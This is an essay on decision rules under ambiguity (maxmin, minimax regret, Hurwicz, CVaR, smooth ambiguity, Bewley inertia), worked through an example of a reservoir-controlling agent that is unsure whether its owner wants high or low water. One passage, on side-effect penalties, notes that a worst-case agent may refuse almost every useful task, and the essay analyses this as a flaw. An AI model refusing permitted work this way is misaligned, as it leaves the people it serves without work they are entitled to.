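Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, and they varied. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, for example, followed Savage's axioms. But several people who had felt committed to the axioms reconsidered their choices and decided to stick with them, even though those choices violated the axioms. Savage was one of these people, at least when Ellsberg last asked. This matters more than a count of answers would, because Savage defended the axioms as rules that people would want to follow on reflection.

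A defender of Savage can reply that the agent is counting bad possibilities twice, since its best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg imagines a cautious person answering that the estimate rests on very little evidence, and that it is sensible to favour actions whose expected value does not depend much on which estimate is right. At the reservoir, if the agent cannot ask the owner, only a score of J = 0 has this property. Its expected value is 0 at every credence, while that of any other score changes sign at p = 0.5.

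Urn examples also make finding a probability look too easy. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, point out that what people know about the unknown urn is perfectly symmetric between the colours, which makes 50% a tempting answer. They contrast this with John, a 70-year-old smoker who enters his medical details into five online calculators to find his ten-year risk of heart disease and gets answers ranging from 25% to 53%. John can't appeal to symmetry, because he has relevant information, but that information isn't enough to settle on one number. The reservoir agent is often in the same position. R and −R are mirror images, but if the owner used to raise the level, and we assume that people usually further their own aims, then p is above one half by an unknown amount.

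### Axioms for a cautious agent

Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied axioms for the worst-case rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), using Anscombe and Aumann's setting of horse races and roulette wheels. Four of the axioms are standard: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, they are continuous, the agent prefers a policy that does better in every state, and it is not indifferent to everything. The other two replace the independence axiom, which the worst-case agent violates.

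Certainty-independence still requires that mixing a third policy h into both f and g leave their ranking unchanged, but only if h is constant, meaning that it gives the same result in every state. Lowering the level is not constant, since it scores −10 or +10 depending on the sign, so the axiom allows the agent's ranking to change when lowering is mixed into both options. Asking the owner is constant, because it scores 9 either way. An equal mix of asking and raising scores 9.5 or −0.5, while an equal mix of asking and leaving the gate alone scores 4.5 either way. The agent preferred leaving the gate alone before the mixing and still does, because asking adds the same amount in both states and so does not hedge against the unknown sign.

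The other new axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Raising and lowering each score −10 at worst, but an even mixture of them scores 0 under both signs. Such mixing often helps a worst-case agent but never helps an expected-value agent.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that

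$$f \succeq g \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \ge \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

For the reservoir, C is an interval of values of p. The agent's preferences determine C uniquely, and they determine u up to the choice of zero and unit. Maximising expected value is the special case in which C contains only one distribution. This happens exactly when the agent satisfies the full independence axiom.

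The theorem therefore supports the worst-case rule in the same way that Savage's theorem supports expected value, and it has the same limitation. It lets us infer C from an agent's choices but does not determine what C should be. C need not contain every probability that the evidence allows. For example, an agent whose evidence allows any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 might still choose as if C ran only from 0.4 to 0.6.

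### Completing a partial ranking

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) prove a later theorem about an agent with two rankings of policies. The first ranking contains only the preferences that the agent can prove to others, so it may leave many pairs unranked. The second contains preferences that nobody can prove wrong, and it must rank every pair because the agent eventually has to choose.

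The provable ranking satisfies full independence, and Gilboa and colleagues show that it must follow the unanimity rule. One policy ranks above another only if it has at least as high an expected score under every distribution in a set. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent can prove that asking the owner is better than leaving the gate alone, but not that raising the level is. Some versions of the unanimity rule fill such gaps by keeping to the status quo. Gilboa and colleagues fill them with two conditions that connect the rankings:

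- Consistency requires the agent to act on whatever it can prove.
- Caution requires it to like a constant policy at least as much as an uncertain one, unless it can prove that the uncertain policy is at least as good.

These conditions, together with standard requirements on each ranking, lead to the worst-case rule over the same set of distributions. Suppose the reservoir agent could avoid raising the level by accepting a sure loss. Raising has an expected score between −4 and +6. This is better than a sure loss of 5 at every credence in the range, so by Consistency the agent raises the level. If the sure loss is 3, raising is worse at p = 0.3, so raising is not provably better, and by Caution the agent accepts the loss. The agent switches at a sure loss of exactly 4, so it values raising at its lowest expected score. The same reasoning applies to any policy. Uncertainty aversion follows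 from Caution, so it does not have to be assumed.

Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as essential to their interpretation and describe Caution as "a much more demanding assumption". Under Caution, a single unfavourable distribution stops the agent from strictly preferring a gamble, however well the gamble does under all the others. This can look unreasonable if C represents hard evidence. For example, if the evidence puts p anywhere from 0.49 to 0.99, raising the level has an expected score between −0.2 and +9.8, but the agent still leaves the gate alone.

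Without Caution, the agent can complete its ranking in other ways, either by applying the worst-case rule to a smaller set inside C or by adopting full independence and choosing a single credence from C. An expected-value agent with p = 0.55 and a worst-case agent both respect everything that can be proved from the range 0.3 to 0.8, so they disagree about how to rank options when the range doesn't settle the matter. Expected-value agents accept an arbitrary number to keep independence, while worst-case agents give up independence and accept a strong bias towards certainty.

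### From facts to values

These theorems all concern uncertainty about facts, but we can apply them to uncertainty about an objective by treating the true objective as the unknown state. In the reservoir example, the two states are then "the owner wants high water" and "the owner wants low water", and C is a range of probabilities for the first. The mathematics still works, but two of its assumptions are harder to defend when the uncertainty is about an objective.

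One assumption is that the agent can rank outcomes that are certain. Gilboa and colleagues assume this explicitly, so that any gap in the provable ranking comes from doubt about probabilities. They note that unsettled tastes would also create gaps. If the outcomes are water levels, the reservoir agent has unsettled tastes.

The other assumption is that a single utility function applies in every state. The reservoir agent violates it for the same reason that it violates Savage's P3. Savage's remedy of describing outcomes more fully fixes both problems, but it also puts the two objectives on one scale and makes many of the constant policies in the axioms impossible. No policy can deliver "high water that the owner wanted" to an owner who wants low water, yet the theorems require the agent to rank that policy against the others. The scores 0 and 9 avoid this problem because the agent can get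 them under either sign.

A different theorem avoids the unknown state altogether. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, considers an agent that faces lotteries with known odds but has no clear evaluation of the prizes. Maccheroni gives necessary and sufficient conditions for its preferences between lotteries p and q to have the form

$$p \succeq q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \min_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \min_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}_q[u],$$

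where U is a set of utility functions. (Here p and q are lotteries, not credences.) The agent behaves as though it worked out the expected utility of each lottery under every function in U and kept the lowest figure. This is a more natural description of the reservoir, where a gate setting leads to known water levels and only their value is in doubt. With U = {R, −R}, no probability of R appears anywhere.

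Maccheroni's formula can also represent a credence set. At credence p the mean reward is (2p − 1)R, so a range of credences from 0.3 to 0.8 corresponds to the two utility functions −0.4R and 0.6R. These functions do not separate credence from the scale of the reward, so an observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell whether 0.6R reflects a credence of 0.8 or certainty about a weaker objective.

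### The worst-case rule at the reservoir

If the agent knows only that its objective is R or −R, a policy that scores J under R has a worst-case score of

$$\min(J, -J) = -|J|.$$

| Policy | Worst-case score |
|---|---|
| Raise the level | −10 |
| Lower the level | −10 |
| Raise with probability 0.7, otherwise lower | −4 |
| Leave the gate alone | 0 |
| Ask the owner, then do as the owner wishes | 9 |

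Under the worst-case rule, an agent that does not know the sign of its objective asks for it if possible. If it cannot ask, the best score it can guarantee is J = 0. Scoring zero is not always the same as doing nothing. If high and low water cancel out in the total, the agent can also score zero by raising the level for half the year and lowering it for the other half.

If an agent can narrow p to a range, its worst expected score lies at one end of that range, because the score, (2p − 1)J, is linear in p. Raising the level does worst at the lowest p, and lowering it does worst at the highest.

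| Credence set | Worst case of raising | Worst case of lowering | Choice without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | −8 | +2 | Lower fully |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | −2 | −8 | J = 0 |
| 0.49 to 0.9 | −0.2 | −8 | J = 0 |
| 0.51 to 0.9 | +0.2 | −8 | Raise fully |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | +2 | −8 | Raise fully |

The agent moves the gate only if the whole range lies on one side of 0.5. With a range of 0.6 to 0.9, every credence favours raising, and the agent raises the level as far as an expected-value agent would. With 0.4 to 0.9, it leaves the gate alone, although most of the range favours raising and the midpoint of 0.65 gives an expected score of 3. The worst-case rule replaces the sudden jump at 0.5 that makes expected-value agents look reckless with two jumps, separated by a zone in which the agent aims for zero. A small change at one end of the range can still send the gate from its resting position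 to its limit.

Ellsberg thought a pure worst-case rule wastes evidence, and proposed scoring each policy by a weighted average of its expected value under the agent's best estimate and its lowest expected value. The weight on the best estimate, c, measures the agent's confidence in it. For the range 0.4 to 0.9 with a best estimate of 0.65, raising the level scores 3c − 2(1 − c), so the agent raises the level if c is above 0.4. This rule uses more of the agent's knowledge than the pure worst-case rule, but it also needs a best estimate and a value for c, which an agent that could defend only a range may be unable to supply.

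### The least favourable credence

Worst-case agents are closer to expected-value agents than their caution suggests. Imagine an opponent who chooses p from the agent's range, without seeing its policy, in order to make its expected score as low as possible. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, study this game for agents that do not know which MDP they are in. They show that in finite problems with a known reward function and a fixed last step, it makes no difference to the result whether the agent or the opponent commits first. The proof uses only the fact that expected scores are linear in the opponent's probabilities and in the agent's mixture of policies. That holds for an unknown sign too, so long as no evidence about it arrives on the way:

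$$\max_{J}\, \min_{p}\, (2p-1)J \;=\; \min_{p}\, \max_{J}\, (2p-1)J \;=\; \min_{p}\, 10\,|2p-1|$$

Here J runs from −10 to 10. The opponent chooses the credence closest to 0.5 because that makes the agent's best expected score as low as possible. If the range is 0.6 to 0.9, the opponent chooses 0.6, and the worst-case agent acts as an expected-value agent with p = 0.6 would. If the range is 0.4 to 0.9, the opponent chooses 0.5, and the best expected score is 0.

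However, the equivalence is only partial at a credence of 0.5. An expected-value agent with this credence might raise the level fully, which has a worst case of −2 over the range. Only J = 0 is best for both agents. An agent that knows the least favourable credence therefore knows how much it can guarantee, but doesn't always know which action guarantees it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that an opponent free to choose any distribution can choose one in which every reward is zero, and the agent then learns nothing useful about how to act. For this reason they use regret, the shortfall from the best policy. In the sign-flip case, the opponent needs only even odds on R and −R to make the mean reward zero in every state, so it can cancel the agent's objective whenever the range of allowed probabilities includes 0.5.

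### When only a side effect is in doubt

A worst-case agent becomes more useful if it is sure of part of its objective. If the candidates are A + B and A − B, and a policy scores J_A and J_B on the two components, the smaller of its two possible totals is

$$J_A - |J_B|.$$

The worst-case agent pursues A and is penalised for moving B in either direction. An expected-value agent with p = 0.5 maximises J_A alone.

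Suppose the reservoir also has turbines. The agent knows that the owner wants electricity (A), but still does not know whether the owner wants the water high or low (B). Running the turbines lowers the water level.

| Policy | J_A (electricity) | J_B (water level) | Expected score at p = 0.5 | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the turbines fully | 6 | −8 | 6 | −2 |
| Run them gently | 4 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
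| Leave everything alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected-value agent runs the turbines fully and gives no weight to nearly emptying the reservoir, while the worst-case agent runs them gently. Many people would want a machine with unclear instructions to behave in the second way, and AI researchers have proposed similar penalties to discourage side effects. In the worst-case rule, the penalty follows from doubt about whether the owner would welcome the side effect or hate it, rather than from a separate rule against interference.

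The more ignorant the agent takes itself to be about the sign, the wider its credence set and the larger the penalty for side effects. If the set ranges from 0.5 − w to 0.5 + w, the worst-case score is J_A − 2w|J_B|. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, running the turbines fully scores 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.4 and running them gently scores 3.8, so the agent runs them fully. It would run them gently only if the range were wider than about 0.36 to 0.64.

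The penalty can also grow out of proportion when there are many side effects. If each could be good or bad regardless of the others, then in the worst case all of them are harmful and the penalties add up. A hundred side effects of size 0.1 would subtract 10 points, enough to cancel any benefit the turbines could bring. If the signs were independent coin tosses, the hundred effects would typically add up to a gain or loss of about 1, and the chance of all of them being harmful would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A worst-case agent that cannot rule out this combination may refuse almost every useful task, since most actions have many small effects that nobody has told it how to value. The full penalty makes more sense if all the signs depend on a single misreading, because they would then go wrong together.

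### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected that people who avoid the unknown urn are overlooking a simple remedy. They can toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. This gives them an even chance of winning whatever the colour of the ball, as with the known urn. Ellsberg found that many people preferred to bet on red from the known urn even when it held only 49 red balls in 100, although a coin toss would have given them a 50% chance with the unknown urn.

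At the reservoir, the agent can toss a coin to decide whether to raise or lower the level. Its expected score is 0 under both R and −R, so −|J| is 0, and the worst-case rule ranks the toss equal to leaving the gate alone. But the toss is certain to move the water to an extreme and has an even chance of scoring −10. This is a problem for anyone who recommends the rule because it is cautious.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, identifies three weaknesses in Raiffa's argument, one of which concerns the order of calculation. If the agent averages over the coin first and then takes the worst sign, the coin scores 0. If it takes the worst sign separately for heads and for tails, it gets −10 each time, so the average is −10. Saito's model gives a weight δ to the first calculation and 1 − δ to the second, so the coin scores −10(1 − δ). The agent therefore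 prefers to leave the gate alone whenever δ is below 1.

Saito considers both calculations legitimate, and suggests that the second makes more sense if the ball is drawn after the toss. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) observe that Anscombe and Aumann's framework implicitly settles the ambiguous state first and the coin afterwards, the order that makes the coin a hedge. The reservoir case follows this order, because the owner had a wish before the agent tossed a coin. So the timing gives the agent no reason to reject Raiffa's calculation.

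Saito's point about the available choices is a better defence of Ellsberg's subjects than of the reservoir agent. Ellsberg asked people to compare a particular colour in one urn with the same colour in the other, so they could not let a coin choose the colour. The reservoir agent can either raise or lower the level, and it can toss a coin to decide which.

The remaining weakness is commitment. Once the coin has landed, the agent has lost its hedge, so a worst-case agent that is free to reconsider will leave the gate alone. If it can foresee this, it has no reason to toss the coin. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that can bind itself to the result. Saito cites a result by Kuzmics that an agent will behave as if it were indifferent to ambiguity if it can randomise in its head, stick to the outcome and regard the randomisation as a full hedge. For the reservoir agent with p anywhere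 from 0 to 1, that means behaving like an expected-value agent with p = 0.5, which considers the coin and the untouched gate equally good.

Adding the damage term x²/20 for extreme water levels breaks the tie even for an agent that can commit itself. The damage then subtracts 5 points whichever way the coin lands, so the coin scores −5 under both signs, while leaving the gate alone scores 0.

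## Rules between the average and the worst case

A worst-case agent judges each act by the least favourable credence in its range. Gilboa and Marinacci remark that this rule "seems almost paranoid" if the range is whatever fits the evidence, and that there should be other ways to turn a range of expected scores into one number. Statisticians, economists and banks have devised several. Most give the worst case only part of the weight. Minimax regret still uses the worst case, but applies it to how far each act falls short of the best available one.

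### Minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald applied the worst-case rule to scores. Savage thought this untenable for statistics and applied it to regret, which is the best score available under an objective minus the score of the chosen policy under that same objective. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. (Savage himself preferred the word "loss", because "regret" suggests that the agent will find out what it missed.)

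In Savage's example, an agent has a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 whether or not it is defective. Using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. A worst-case agent replaces the ladder even after it has passed a test, unless the test is infallible. The regret is 2 for replacing a sound ladder and 9 for using a defective one. Trusting a test with a 1% error rate gives an expected regret of at most 0.09 for either kind of ladder, so an agent that minimizes its worst-case expected regret uses the test.

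At the reservoir, a policy that scores J under R has a regret of 10 − J if R is true and 10 + J if −R is true. The larger of the two is 10 + |J|, so an agent that cannot ask the owner minimizes it by choosing J = 0, as a worst-case agent would. The two rules can recommend different choices when the stakes are uneven. Suppose the agent can lower the water further than before, to J = −20, which scores +20 if the owner wants low water.

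| Policy | Regret if R is true | Regret if −R is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise fully (J = 10) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Leave the gate alone (J = 0) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Lower a little (J = −5) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Lower fully (J = −20) | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The agent now chooses J = −5. It acts against R without any evidence against R, because it could miss out on more if −R is true than if R is true. A worst-case agent still chooses 0.

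The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this sort of behaviour. The agent preferred J = 0 to J = −5 until someone also offered it J = −20, and then it chose −5. Savage compares this to a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken because he learns that the butcher also has geese. Savage defended the rule by saying that nobody claimed it finds the best act, only that it is a useful rule of thumb. By the 1972 edition of his book, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

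The worst-case rule has its own oddity, which minimax regret avoids. A bonus that the agent cannot affect can still change its choice. Suppose every policy scores an extra 5 if R is true. A worst-case agent then lowers J to −2.5, where its total is 2.5 under both signs. A regret-minimising agent stays at 0, because the bonus cancels out of every regret.

Neither agent uses any information about p in these calculations. Savage imagines an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that American cars would have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970. Minimax regret advises tossing a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone would have seen that betting against it was sound. He also describes a version for a group whose members disagree about probabilities, which does better here. Each member works out regret from their own expected scores, and the group minimises the largest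 regret that any member faces. If we treat the credences in an agent's range as the members, the regret at credence p is 10|2p − 1| − (2p − 1)J. For a range from p₁ to p₂ that has 0.5 inside it, the regrets at the two ends are equal at

$$J = 10\,\frac{p_1 + p_2 - 1}{p_2 - p_1}.$$

This gives J = 2 for the range 0.3 to 0.8 and J = 6 for 0.4 to 0.9. A worst-case agent chooses 0 in both cases. As p₁ approaches 0.5, J rises smoothly to 10.

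Savage found minimax regret persuasive only when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with what is at stake. Someone who follows the rule can then tell any critic that little can be lost by it. He expected this to happen mostly when an observation can be made at little loss, as in the reservoir example, where asking the owner has a regret of 1 under either sign, compared with 10 for the best policy without asking.

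Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the minimax regret rule to MDPs in which the user can give only bounds on the rewards. They prefer it to the worst-case rule because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if some other policy would have done better under that function. It also guarantees that no policy can beat the chosen one by more than the minimax regret. Their system uses regret to decide which rewards to ask the user about, though calculating it exactly can require a lot of computation.

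### Hurwicz's rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for agents with too little evidence to assign probabilities at all. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, it appeared in a three-page note for the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. The agent takes a weighted average of each policy's worst and best scores. With weight a on the worst score, the value of a policy at the reservoir is

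$$a\min(J,-J) + (1-a)\max(J,-J) = (1-2a)\,|J|.$$

If a is above 0.5, the agent chooses J = 0. If a is below 0.5, it chooses an extreme setting but has no preference between raising and lowering the water. At exactly 0.5, all gate settings tie. Hurwicz meant a to express degrees of caution, but at the reservoir the choice depends only on whether a is above, below or equal to 0.5. When J = −20 is available, the optimistic agent lowers the water fully because that offers the larger possible gain.

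Hurwicz was more interested in the whole family of rules that look only at best and worst cases, and he derived it from axioms that seem harmless. Under one axiom, it doesn't matter which possibility goes with which score. Another lets the agent merge two possibilities if each policy it is comparing scores the same under both. Suppose there are three candidate objectives, and one policy scores (−10, 10, 10) while another scores (10, −10, −10). Each policy scores the same under the last two objectives, so the agent can merge them, which leaves (−10, 10) and (10, −10). These are the same scores in a different order, so the agent must be indifferent between the policies. Reordering the second policy's original scores gives (−10, −10, 10), so the agent must also be indifferent between that and (−10, 10, 10), although the latter is better under one objective and equal under the others. Any other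 middle score would fall between −10 and 10, so it cannot matter either.

The 2020 post points out that the axioms therefore become inconsistent if we add that a policy that is never worse than another and sometimes better must be strictly preferred to it. In a comment, a reader plausibly concludes that anyone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight the middle cases.

With only R and −R there is no middle case, but the reordering axiom still forces the agent to be indifferent between raising and lowering, because they have the same scores in a different order. This holds even if the owner has raised the level every spring. One fix is to average the lowest and highest *expected* scores over a credence set, which Gilboa and Marinacci credit to Jean-Yves Jaffray. For the range 0.3 to 0.8, raising is then worth 6(1 − a) − 4a = 6 − 10a, so the agent raises the level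 fully if a is below 0.6.

Gilboa and Marinacci describe a as the degree of pessimism, but warn that it is surprisingly hard to separate from the set of probabilities. In the reservoir example, an agent with the range 0.3 to 0.8 and a = 0.7 values raising at −1 and lowering at −3. So does an agent with the narrower range 0.425 to 0.675 and a = 0.9. An observer who saw only their choices of gate setting could not tell which agent was better informed and more pessimistic.

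### Averaging over the worst fraction

Banks often have a probability for each outcome but do not want to rely on the average. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje, 2023) describes the two standard measures that banks and regulators use to set capital reserves. Value at risk is the capital needed to cover losses with a given probability, such as 95%. It does not depend on how large the losses are in the other 5% of cases. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in those cases. AI researchers also use it for agents with uncertain rewards, where it is the average score over the worst cases, whose total probability is b.

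Take the policy of raising the level fully, whose bad case, −R, has probability 1 − p. If b is no larger than 1 − p, the worst fraction consists entirely of the bad case and the average is −10. If b is larger, the rest of the fraction comes from the good case, and the average is

$$\frac{-10(1-p) + 10\,\bigl(b-(1-p)\bigr)}{b} = 10\left(1 - \frac{2(1-p)}{b}\right).$$

This is positive only if b exceeds 2(1 − p). The agent therefore raises the level at p = 0.6 if b is above 0.8, at p = 0.75 if b is above 0.5, and at p = 0.9 if b is above 0.2. It lowers the level only if b exceeds 2p. Otherwise it chooses J = 0. With b = 1 it maximises expected value, and as b shrinks towards zero it becomes a worst-case agent.

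The average above is also the expected score of raising at a credence in R of 1 − (1 − p)/b. With p = 0.75 and b = 0.8, for instance, the agent values raising as if its credence in R were about 0.69. CVaR is thus a worst-case rule that specifies how to construct the set of credences, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem did not. However, the construction starts from a single p, so an agent without one cannot use it.

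A closely related rule, the percentile criterion, corresponds to value at risk. The agent picks the policy with the highest score that it can be, say, 90% sure of reaching. At p = 0.9, raising the level gets a score of 10, and it would still get 10 if being wrong scored −1,000. CVaR would take the size of that loss into account. Regan and Boutilier note that the percentile criterion can be less pessimistic than the worst-case rule but gives no bound on performance.

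### Smooth ambiguity

Under CVaR and Hurwicz's rule, the value of a rise in the water level is proportional to its size. If any rise is worth having, the agent therefore chooses the largest one possible. It would choose a smaller rise only under a rule that makes it more cautious as the stakes grow.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule with this property, though their main aim was to separate what an agent believes from how it feels about not knowing. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, a larger set of probabilities may mean less information or more caution. This makes it hard to ask, for example, how a contract should change if one party becomes more cautious while both keep the same information. The smooth rule uses two separate ingredients:

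$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Bigl[\varphi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(f)]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The agent calculates the expected utility of policy f under each probability distribution π that it considers possible. It transforms each expected utility with an increasing function φ, then averages the results, weighting each by μ, the probability it assigns to that π being correct. The shape of φ represents the agent's attitude to uncertainty about π. If φ is linear, the two averages reduce to one and the agent maximises expected value. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes a spread of expected utilities, as a risk-averse investor dislikes a spread of returns.

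A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−cx)/c, where c measures aversion to ambiguity. In an earlier version of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues (2002) prove that linear and exponential functions are the only ones that leave an agent's ranking of its options unchanged whenever every utility rises by the same amount.

To apply this to an unknown sign, let each candidate objective take the place of a π, with probability p on R. The value of a policy is then

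$$V(J) = -\frac{1}{c}\left[p\,e^{-cJ} + (1-p)\,e^{cJ}\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives p e^(−cJ) = (1 − p) e^(cJ), and taking logarithms gives

$$J^{*} = \frac{1}{2c}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

or the nearest limit of the gate if J* lies outside −10 to 10. The table compares the policies that different rules choose when the agent cannot ask the owner.

| Credence p | Expected value | Smooth, c = 0.1 | CVaR, b = 0.6 | Worst case over R and −R |
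|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The expected-value and worst-case rules are limiting cases of the smooth rule. As c approaches zero, J* grows until it hits a limit of the gate for any p other than 0.5, which is the level an expected-value agent chooses. As c increases, J* shrinks towards 0, the worst-case agent's choice, unless p is 0 or 1. With c = 1, even a credence of 0.9 moves the level by only 1.1.

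For small J, φ(J) is close to J − cJ²/2 apart from a constant, and with c = 0.1 this is J − J²/20. An expected-value agent that subtracts x²/20 for the damage done by extreme water levels therefore behaves almost identically to the smooth agent near p = 0.5. For fixed gate settings, a follower of Savage could also correctly describe the smooth agent in the table as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is φ of the score. The two differ when the agent can toss a coin to choose the setting. The smooth agent averages over the coin toss before applying φ, so at p = 0.5 it rates Raiffa's coin as good as leaving the gate alone, whereas the expected-utility maximiser applies φ to the final score and rejects the coin.

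The rule departs further from Savage's when the agent is unsure of p itself. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager whose experts report different probabilities. Suppose one expert on the reservoir's owner says p = 0.3, another says 0.8, and the agent trusts them equally. An expected-value agent averages the reports to 0.55 and raises the level fully. A policy J has an expected score of −0.4J under the first report and 0.6J under the second, and the smooth agent's best choice is J = ln(1.5)/c, or about 4.1 with c = 0.1. If the experts say 0.6 and 0.9 instead, both expected scores rise with J, so the smooth agent raises the level fully however large c is.

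If p = 0.6 comes from a record of 100 past instructions, the agent has one well-founded π, so φ makes no difference and the agent should raise the level fully. The table's figure of 2.0 is for an agent whose 0.6 is a guess. Klibanoff and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that a guess of 20% deserves more caution than a lottery with a known 20% chance.

Gilboa and Marinacci object that the smooth rule requires the agent to know a lot. An agent that could not defend a single value of p must now supply a whole distribution over values of p. Another difficulty is that Klibanoff and colleagues derive the rule partly from bets on which probability is right, and they admit that nobody may be able to check who has won. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive it in Anscombe and Aumann's setting instead, and study the case in which the agent believes that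 data could reveal the true probabilities. The reservoir agent can believe this if the owner will eventually answer a question, but not if it will only ever see behaviour that fits both signs.

### Multiplier and variational preferences

The macroeconomists Hansen and Sargent arrived at similar behaviour from a different worry, that an agent's model is only an approximation. As Gilboa and Marinacci explain, the agent has a reference model but guards against others nearby. At the reservoir, we can imagine an opponent who may move the agent's credence from p to some other value q, but pays more the further it moves it. The agent values a policy at

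$$\min_{q}\,\Bigl\{(2q-1)J + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Bigr\}.$$

The penalty is again a KL divergence, and a large θ means that the agent trusts p. These are called multiplier preferences. The minimum is −θ ln(p e^(−J/θ) + (1 − p) e^(J/θ)), which ranks policies exactly as the smooth rule does with c = 1/θ, so θ = 10 reproduces the smooth column of the table. The higher the agent raises the water, the more the opponent gains by lowering q. The agent stops at J*, where q falls to one half and going further has no expected benefit, unless it reaches the limit of the gate first.

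Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini generalised this in 2006 to variational preferences, which allow any convex penalty in place of the KL term. The worst-case rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero for every q in the credence set and infinite for any other. Their axioms weaken certainty-independence, which requires the agent to rank two policies the same way however much of a constant policy is mixed into both. An agent may sensibly refuse a gamble but accept one part of it mixed with 99 parts of a constant, because the mixture has hardly any uncertainty left. The weaker axiom permits this, so an agent can satisfy it while being willing to raise the water by 2 but not by 10.

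### Where the extra number comes from

Apart from minimax regret, each of these rules needs a number that no evidence about the owner can supply. A critic may well object that they only move the difficulty from p to another number. The expected-value agent had to justify setting p at 0.51 rather than 0.49. Hurwicz's agent must justify a in the same way, because a small change in a can flip its choice between leaving the gate alone and going to an extreme. A CVaR agent with p = 0.75 has this problem at b = 0.5. The smooth rule has no such jump, but c depends on the units of the scores. If all the scores are multiplied by 10, c = 0.1 has to become 0.01 to describe the same agent.

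The usual reply is that a, b and c describe an attitude, not a fact. Gilboa and Marinacci call attitude to ambiguity "a taste trait". Disliking ambiguity is no more a mistake than disliking risk, whereas a credence can be badly calibrated. We need only measure the attitude, for example by asking for the largest sure loss the person would accept to avoid raising the level fully when p is 0.5. If the answer is 4.3, c is about 0.1 under the smooth rule, a is about 0.72 under Hurwicz's rule, and b is about 0.70 under CVaR.

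When p rises to 0.75, the smooth agent raises the level by 5.5, the CVaR agent raises it fully, and Hurwicz's agent, applying its rule directly to R and −R, leaves the gate alone. All three match the same stated attitude, so measuring a person's caution does not settle which rule describes it. Asking more questions, at other credences and with other stakes, could narrow down the candidate rules.

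The reply also leaves open whose attitude should count. The reservoir agent acts for the owner, and if it could ask the owner how cautious to be, it could presumably ask about the water too. But the owner can state in advance how much caution they want, and the agent can then apply that to many later instructions, including those whose sign it cannot check in time.

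## Whether doing nothing is a safe choice

The rules discussed so far rank every pair of policies, but they require an arbitrary credence, a strong bias towards certainty or a number for the agent's caution. An agent that rejects all three can leave some pairs unranked, but it then needs another way to decide what to do. Bewley (1986) proposed in *Knightian Decision Theory* that it stay with the status quo. This sounds cautious, and people often assume that a machine with unclear instructions can do little harm by leaving things alone.

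### Bewley's inertia

Bewley's theory drops the axiom of completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's framework. The agent has a set C of probability distributions and follows the unanimity rule:

$$f \succ g \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] > \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)] \ \text{ for every } P \in C.$$

Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, that the agent gives up the status quo only for something it prefers.

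At the reservoir, moving from a policy that scores J′ to one that scores J changes the expected score by (2p − 1)(J − J′). If p lies between 0.3 and 0.8, 2p − 1 can be negative or positive, so any change in J raises the expected score for some values of p and lowers it for others. No gate setting is better than another across the whole range, so the agent keeps the current setting by inertia, even if J is not 0 there. If the last operator left the water at its highest level, the agent keeps it there and accepts an expected score that could be as low as −4. A worst-case agent would move to J = 0.

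*Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) cites an experiment in which Roca and colleagues gave subjects an option in an Ellsberg-type problem and then offered to exchange it. Subjects tended to keep what they had, even if it was ambiguous and the alternative was not. An observer who saw only their choices would have concluded that they liked ambiguity.

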